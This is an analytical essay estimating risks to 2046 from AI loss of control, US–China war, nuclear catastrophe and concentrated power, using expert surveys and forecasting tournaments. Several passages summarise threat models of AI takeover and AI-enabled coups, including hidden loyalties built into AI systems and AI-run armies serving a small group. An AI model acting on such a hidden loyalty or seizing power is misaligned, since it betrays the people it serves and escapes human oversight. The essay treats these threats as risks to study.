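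AI researchers are also divided. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. On one question, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Depending on the wording, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

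A newer survey of AI researchers, from November 2026, found that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Their support for this policy doesn't show how probable they think loss of control is, since someone could want a slowdown because of a 2% risk, or oppose one despite a 20% risk because they expected the slowdown to fail.

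### Who has forecast AI well?

Superforecasters have the best record on world events, but not on AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it, though not by much. The institute's scoring of short-term questions from the 2022 tournament also found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

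Some of the mistakes were enormous:

- Todd, himself a LEAP panellist, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most, but AI reached 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. It had passed that by July.
- In December 2024 the median of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

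Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks and fairly close for two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth or employment at first. The small effect so far supports the argument that new technology spreads slowly.

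The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, their own group's scenario, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace it described, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts made at the time.

Their dates also change a great deal. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a forecast that can shift by more than a year in three months should not be treated as precise.

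This record is a good reason to expect powerful AI earlier than LEAP's median expert does, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of that AI.

### Why good forecasts of AI may not mean good forecasts of catastrophe

The risk is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough by 2046, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, people lose control of it for good.

| Chance of powerful enough AI by 2046 | If 2% of such cases end in loss of control | If 10% do | If 30% do |
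|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 9% | 27% |

Moving from LEAP's timeline to one close to the AI Futures Project's nearly triples the risk, while raising the second part from 2% to 30% multiplies it by fifteen. Todd's review is evidence about the first part only. The two parts are also separate in LEAP's answers, where the experts' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 was just 5% even when they assumed rapid progress.

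The two parts also call for different skills. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score by extending a trend and correcting for past mistakes. There is no such trend for loss of control, which depends on whether training produces dangerous goals, how companies behave under pressure and whether governments act in time. Forecasts can also change the outcome, since people frightened by a warning may take precautions that prevent what it predicted.

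Superforecasters still don't deserve the benefit of the doubt. They usually start from what normally happens and adjust cautiously, which works well for elections and wars. That caution may be why they underestimated AI progress, and it could make them underestimate an unprecedented disaster too. But people who correctly expected rapid progress may have done so partly because they already believed a dramatic story about AI that includes catastrophe.

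Waiting may not show who was right. The sceptics in the 2024 study gave a 99.88% probability to reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1. Even if there were twenty independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of causing harm, there would be a 36% chance that none of them did.

### There is no base rate

Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar past events. No AI has ever taken over, but how reassuring this is depends on when one starts counting.

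A simple formula known as Laplace's rule of succession shows the problem. If an event has not happened in n years, and one began with no idea how common it was, the chance that it happens in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The field of AI dates from 1956, so it has gone 70 years without a takeover, and the rule gives a 22% chance of one in the next 20 years. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT came out gives 80%. Counting every technology that people have feared, none of which has taken over the world, gives a figure close to zero. Each calculation applies the formula correctly, and the results differ because of the comparison chosen.

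A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when the disaster would leave no survivors. Any forecaster who checks the past will find that human extinction has not happened, however likely it was, because nobody would be alive to check if it had.

### How surveys can mislead

Survey results depend heavily on who replies. Suppose 30% of AI researchers are very worried, and 20% of them reply to a survey but only 10% of the other researchers do. Worried researchers would then make up 46% of the replies. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, has argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys because they misunderstand the methods, but no method can fully rule out this kind of bias when participation is voluntary.

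Panels chosen by their organisers have a similar problem. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. In 2026, after four years of very fast progress, LEAP's experts gave 2%. The best explanation is probably that the tournament recruited people who had chosen to study existential risks, while LEAP's membership is much broader. Christiano and the AI Futures Project are self-selected in the same way as the tournament's specialists. But economists and company scientists who are less worried aren't necessarily more reliable if they have never thought hard about loss of control.

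Question wording also makes the estimates hard to interpret. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years. Respondents may have thought nearly all the risk would come within a century, or they may have picked a small round number regardless of the wording.

In LEAP's early results, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI best matched the rapid scenario. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after critics objected. These are different claims, because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while being certain that the other 77% would be right. The AGI forecast is also a prediction about the panel's opinion, in this case when the panel will agree that AGI exists.

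Small details can also decide whether an event counts. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey on government restrictions closed, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released the models.

Finally, a median can fail to reflect a minority who think the risk is high. If five people put a risk at 1% and four put it at 40%, the median is 1% and the average is 18%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has some reason to look at the average, unless it can show that the four are mistaken.

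### An estimate for 2046

AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work seems likely by the end of 2046, with a probability of perhaps 80%. That is far above the one-third chance implied by LEAP, because forecasters like its members have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, and progress has sped up since they answered. It is below the near-certainty of the AI Futures Project because war, regulation or an unexpected technical barrier could still cause a long delay.

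If such AI does arrive, a 10% chance of permanently losing control of it by 2046 seems reasonable. LEAP's rapid scenario implies about a 4% chance by then of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. That figure leaves out a takeover that kills fewer people, but it includes mass killings by people who use AI as a weapon. Christiano's figures imply 30% or more. LEAP's panel probably deserves more weight because its members hold a wider range of views, but it answered before the July attack showed how badly oversight can fail.

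Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. With a 50% chance of sufficiently powerful AI and a 2% chance of then losing control, the result would be 1%. With 95% and 30%, it would be about 29%. The estimate for sufficiently powerful AI is based on a long record of measured progress, but the estimate for then losing control is close to a guess, and more benchmark results will do little to improve it.

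Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. An 8% risk spread evenly over twenty years is well below that threshold, at about 2% in any five years. If nearly all of the risk fell in the five years after AI first surpassed people, the risk in that period would be nearly 8%, which is close to the threshold.

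## How probable are war and concentrated power over the same period?

The United States and China have perhaps a 20% chance of fighting a war by the end of 2046, and there is perhaps a 2% to 3% chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than ten million people. Much of this danger would exist without AI, and nobody has a good estimate of how much AI adds. Companies will almost certainly shape some AI rules to serve their own interests, but nobody has a usable estimate of how likely a small group is to seize power with AI's help.

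### What counts as a war?

The most careful forecasts come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024). The study surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters that year, who typically spent nine hours on the questions. It asked how likely a nuclear catastrophe was before 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than ten million people within five years. It also asked how likely smaller conflicts were by 2030, and how much each would raise the risk of a catastrophe.

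| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Effect on experts' forecast of nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% | 2.3 times as high |
| Fighting between China and the US kills 500 people by 2030 | 10% | 6% | 1.8 times as high |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 people by 2030 | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 times as high |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% | |

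An invasion of Taiwan would raise the experts' estimate of the risk from 5% to about 11.5%. To be consistent, they would have to put the risk at about 2.8% without an invasion. Only part of the difference is due to the invasion itself, because an invasion would also show that the world was more dangerous than people had thought.

The experts considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe. They typically gave a 10% to 15% chance that a conflict between China and the United States would be the main cause if one happened. Multiplying that by the 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe gives about a 0.5% to 0.75% risk of one caused mainly by a US–China conflict.

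Some of these estimates are weakly supported. Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters estimated how a conflict involving China would change the nuclear risk, and very few participants lived in East Asia. The superforecasters' answers also fit badly with earlier ones. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave a lower chance that they would kill ten million people by 2045. The groups and dates differ slightly, but a smaller disaster should be more probable.

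The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison with AI because it used the same death toll and date for both. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 1.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, and AI a 0.7% chance. Specialists, each forecasting for their own field, gave AI the higher probability, at 5% compared with 3.4% for nuclear weapons.

### Is a war over Taiwan becoming more likely?

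US officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has set them back and left only two active members on the seven-seat commission that runs the military. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official said 2028 could become "pretty sporty" if the ruling party wins again.

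Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had already moved in the same direction. In an earlier snapshot of the question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), they gave a 20% chance of an invasion by 2028 and 41% by 2035. In November 2025, their figure for 2028 was down to 10%.

Foreign policy experts sound much more worried. In *Welcome to 2036* (2026), Aylward, Engelke and colleagues report that 70% of 447 people surveyed by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier. More than 40% expected a world war, and 22% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon.

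These percentages are shares of respondents, so they can't be read as probabilities. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 45% to 55%, the share who said they expected one could go from zero to 100%. A small change in opinion among people who think the odds are about even could therefore produce a rise as large as the one from 50% to 70%.

The United States might not fight if China invaded Taiwan. In Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022), forecasters gave a 65% chance that it would respond with force. Combined with a 41% chance of invasion by 2035, this implies a 27% chance of fighting between the United States and China. In November 2025, the forecast for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, a question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021), was 15%. The two figures would roughly agree if the chance of invasion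 by 2035 had halved, as the chance for 2028 did.

### Turning an annual risk into a twenty-year one

Most of these forecasts stop well before 2046. To extend them, one can work out the risk per year and then the chance of getting through twenty years without a war. If the risk each year is p, the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of war is 0.5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for twenty years is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of war is about 9.5%. Multiplying 0.5% by 20 gives 10%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut is misleading when the risks are large.

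| Annual risk | Multiplied by 20 | Actual risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 100% | 64.2% |

The calculation assumes that today's annual risk is close to the average over the next twenty years. The risk can vary from year to year without changing the result much. Ten years at 0.1% followed by ten at 0.9% also give about 9.5%. But if a new weapon or a new leader raises the average, a figure based on a low-risk year will be far too low.

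Forecasts for Taiwan show how misleading it can be to extend a short-term forecast over a longer period. In December 2025 the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island in the next six months. At that rate the chance by 2035 would be about 17%. Yet Metaculus forecasters had just put the chance of a full-scale blockade alone by then at 70%. Either they expected the danger to rise steeply, or the two groups disagreed.

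Long forecasts are not always consistent with short ones. Metaculus put the chance of a US–China war at 15% before 2035 and also at 15% before 2050, which are consistent only if there is no risk between 2035 and 2050. The shorter forecast implies a 30% chance over twenty years, and the longer one implies about 13%. Only 60 people had answered the longer question, compared with 575 for the shorter one.

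The superforecasters put the chance of US–China fighting by 2030 at 6%, which comes to roughly 20% over twenty years. The experts put it at 10%, which comes to roughly 30%. A 20% chance of a conflict that kills at least 500 people by the end of 2046 therefore seems reasonable. The estimate would be higher without the recent signs that China is not ready.

The extra time hardly changes the forecasts of 5% and 1% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* reported an early figure from the same study of 0.092% a year, or 1.8% over twenty years. The estimate of 2% to 3% leans towards the superforecasters because they have a better record on wars than on AI, although nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

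### How much of the risk comes from AI?

The figures so far cover war for any reason, so attributing the whole 20% to AI rivalry would be a serious mistake. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone worried about a race to AGI, and the reasons US officials gave for their latest assessment had nothing to do with AI.

Isolating AI's part would require comparing the risk with the risk in a world without advanced AI. If AI made a US–China war 25% more likely than it would otherwise be, then the 20% risk would be 16% without AI, and AI would add 4 percentage points. The 25% is invented for illustration, and no published forecast makes this comparison.

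AI could make war more likely in several ways. Rendall and colleagues point out that military AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that some governments might let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two rival countries could each believe they would win. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

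A country might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is most plausible when the leading country cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extraordinarily dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would give them less reason to attack. They have probably taken it more seriously since the heads of several AI companies began warning about it in public.

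AI could also reduce the risk, for example by helping countries check that rivals are keeping an arms-control agreement, or by giving leaders better information. Most of the foreign policy experts in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* apparently expect the harmful effects to be stronger. Their survey for the Council on Foreign Relations, run from April to June 2026, found that respondents thought military AI made a great-power conflict more likely, though respondents were not asked how much more likely.

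The closest thing to an estimate of AI's share of nuclear risk comes from Williams and colleagues, who asked how the risk of nuclear catastrophe would change if governments adopted a policy of AI risk assessment. The median expert thought the policy would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. If the policy worked only by making AI safer, AI would have to account for at least that share of the risk. But governments that could agree on such a policy would probably also have better relations, which would lower the risk for other reasons.

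### Captured rules and dominant companies

Besides regulatory capture, concentrated power can mean market dominance, where two or three companies or governments control frontier AI, or a seizure of power, where a small group uses AI to take over a country. A company could dominate the market without capturing its regulators, and both market dominance and regulatory capture could happen without anyone planning a coup.

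Companies will almost certainly capture at least one important AI rule by 2046. Suppose governments adopt 50 such rules, each with only a 5% chance of capture. If the cases were independent, the chance of at least one capture would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. In reality the same companies lobby on many of the rules, so success with one would make success with others more likely. That would somewhat lower the chance of at least one capture but raise the chance of many.

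Whether companies will capture AI policy as a whole is a much more important question, but there is no usable probability for it. Studies of industry influence have not yet shown that it changed a particular rule, so there is no past rate of capture to extrapolate from. Respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey named regulatory capture among their main domestic concerns about AI, and nearly 70% expected frontier AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state group. These answers show that people who follow policy are worried, but companies can use leverage to push for good rules as well as bad ones.

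The survey also found that 46% of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models by 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of countries and other groups. Few chose anything in the middle. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The Council recruited respondents mostly from its own members, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or over, so a younger sample might well have produced a majority for concentration.

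Market evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether control of frontier AI will become concentrated. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously, and few companies can pay for a frontier training run. But American businesses are also switching to cheap Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that the leading companies cannot charge whatever they like. A fair guess is a 50% chance that two or three actors will control the frontier at some point before 2046. The chance would be higher if AI systems greatly sped up work on their successors.

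Safety measures could also concentrate AI. In the survey, 43% thought that a binding international treaty would do so, perhaps because they imagined limits like those on nuclear weapons. More than 60% thought that a serious accident or the nationalisation of an AI company would. A government that took over a leading developer to make it safer would acquire the company's power.

### Could a small group seize power with AI?

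A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and many coups fail because they refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three routes:

- Leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A president could do this with an AI-run army, for example.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then use. The systems behave normally until that person needs them.
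- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is good at planning, hacking or designing weapons, while everyone else has much weaker systems.

Davidson and colleagues present the risk of an AI-enabled coup as closely related to AI takeover. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, but in a coup it acts for the small group that controls it. In an accompanying post, they call the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

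That is a judgement about importance, and it can't be turned into a percentage. Past coups are a poor base rate, because most took place in countries with weak institutions and relied on human soldiers. One could instead multiply the chances of each necessary step. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of powerful enough AI by 2046, a 30% chance that a small group then controls it, a 10% chance that the group tries to seize power and a 30% chance that it succeeds. The chance of a successful seizure is then 0.7%. Doubling the last three guesses gives 5.8%, and halving them gives 0.09%. The evidence rules out neither figure, so the calculation is useful for seeing which steps matter but not as a forecast.

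People might also lose power without a coup, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, competition pushes people to rely more and more on AI systems, even if each system does what its users want, until the economy and government no longer respond to people. For example, a company that keeps human managers might lose to one that doesn't, and a government that raises its taxes mainly from AI businesses might care less about what workers want.

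There is no usable probability for concentrated power either. Power would concentrate slowly, with no obvious date to mark the change, so forecasters would struggle to agree on whether it had happened. If the concentration became permanent, it would also count as a loss of control in the strictest sense. The 8% estimate for loss of control may therefore already include part of this risk, and adding a separate figure could count that part twice.

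### Likelihood against severity

Capture of a rule may be far more likely than a catastrophe but do less expected harm. If the chance of capture is 90% and the chance of nuclear catastrophe is 2.5%, capture is 36 times as likely. Nuclear catastrophe is then the larger expected harm if it is more than 36 times as bad.

That threshold is easy to meet. Suppose a captured rule costs the public $100 billion and each death counts as a loss of only $1 million, much less than governments usually assume. Ten million deaths would then be a loss of $10 trillion, or 100 times as much. With a 90% chance of capture and a 2.5% chance of nuclear catastrophe, the expected loss would be $90 billion from capture and $250 billion from nuclear catastrophe, before counting the destroyed cities.

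People who disagree about policy sometimes disagree about whether to look at a policy's chance of success or its risk of disaster. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a history of the Cuban missile crisis in which American "hawks" wanted the course most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even if it carried a small risk of disaster. The "doves" wanted the course least likely to lead to nuclear war, even if it was less effective.

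It also matters whether people can undo the harm. A legislature can repeal a rule that serves the industry it regulates. A dominant company can lose its lead, or a court can break it up. But a dictator with an AI-run army might never have to give up power. Even a small chance of that could outweigh a near-certainty of bad rules, though nobody can say by how much without a usable estimate of that chance.

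### Why the risks cannot be ranked separately

A danger can be serious mainly because it makes another one more likely. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of a US–China race to AGI, and that the race would raise the risk of losing control from 4% to 10%. These numbers are illustrative. The total risk of losing control is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%

Preventing the race would reduce this risk from 7% to 4%, so the race accounts for 3 percentage points. Someone who ranked the two risks separately would attribute those points to misaligned AI alone. They might then conclude that rivalry is harmless unless it leads to war, and spend everything on technical research. Counting the points under both risks would also be wrong, because it would count the same disaster twice.

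Capture can work in the same way. Companies might weaken a safety law and so raise the risk of losing control by one percentage point. If losing control would be 1,000 times as bad as the direct harm from weakening the law, the expected harm from the added risk would be ten times the direct harm. A study of prices or competition would then miss most of the expected harm.

Reducing one danger can increase another. If researchers learn to make AI reliably obey its owners, a takeover by misaligned AI becomes less likely but a coup becomes easier. Methods for detecting an AI's hidden goals would help against both, because they might also reveal a hidden loyalty. A strict licensing system could make accidents rarer but leave powerful AI in fewer hands.

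The effect of war on the risk of losing control of AI is the hardest to estimate, because war could raise or lower it. More than half of the respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey thought a US–China conflict would concentrate AI capabilities. Such a conflict would also give both governments a reason to take less care over safety. But a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could delay powerful AI by years, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. That delay could reduce the risk of losing control by 2046, though the war itself would do terrible harm.
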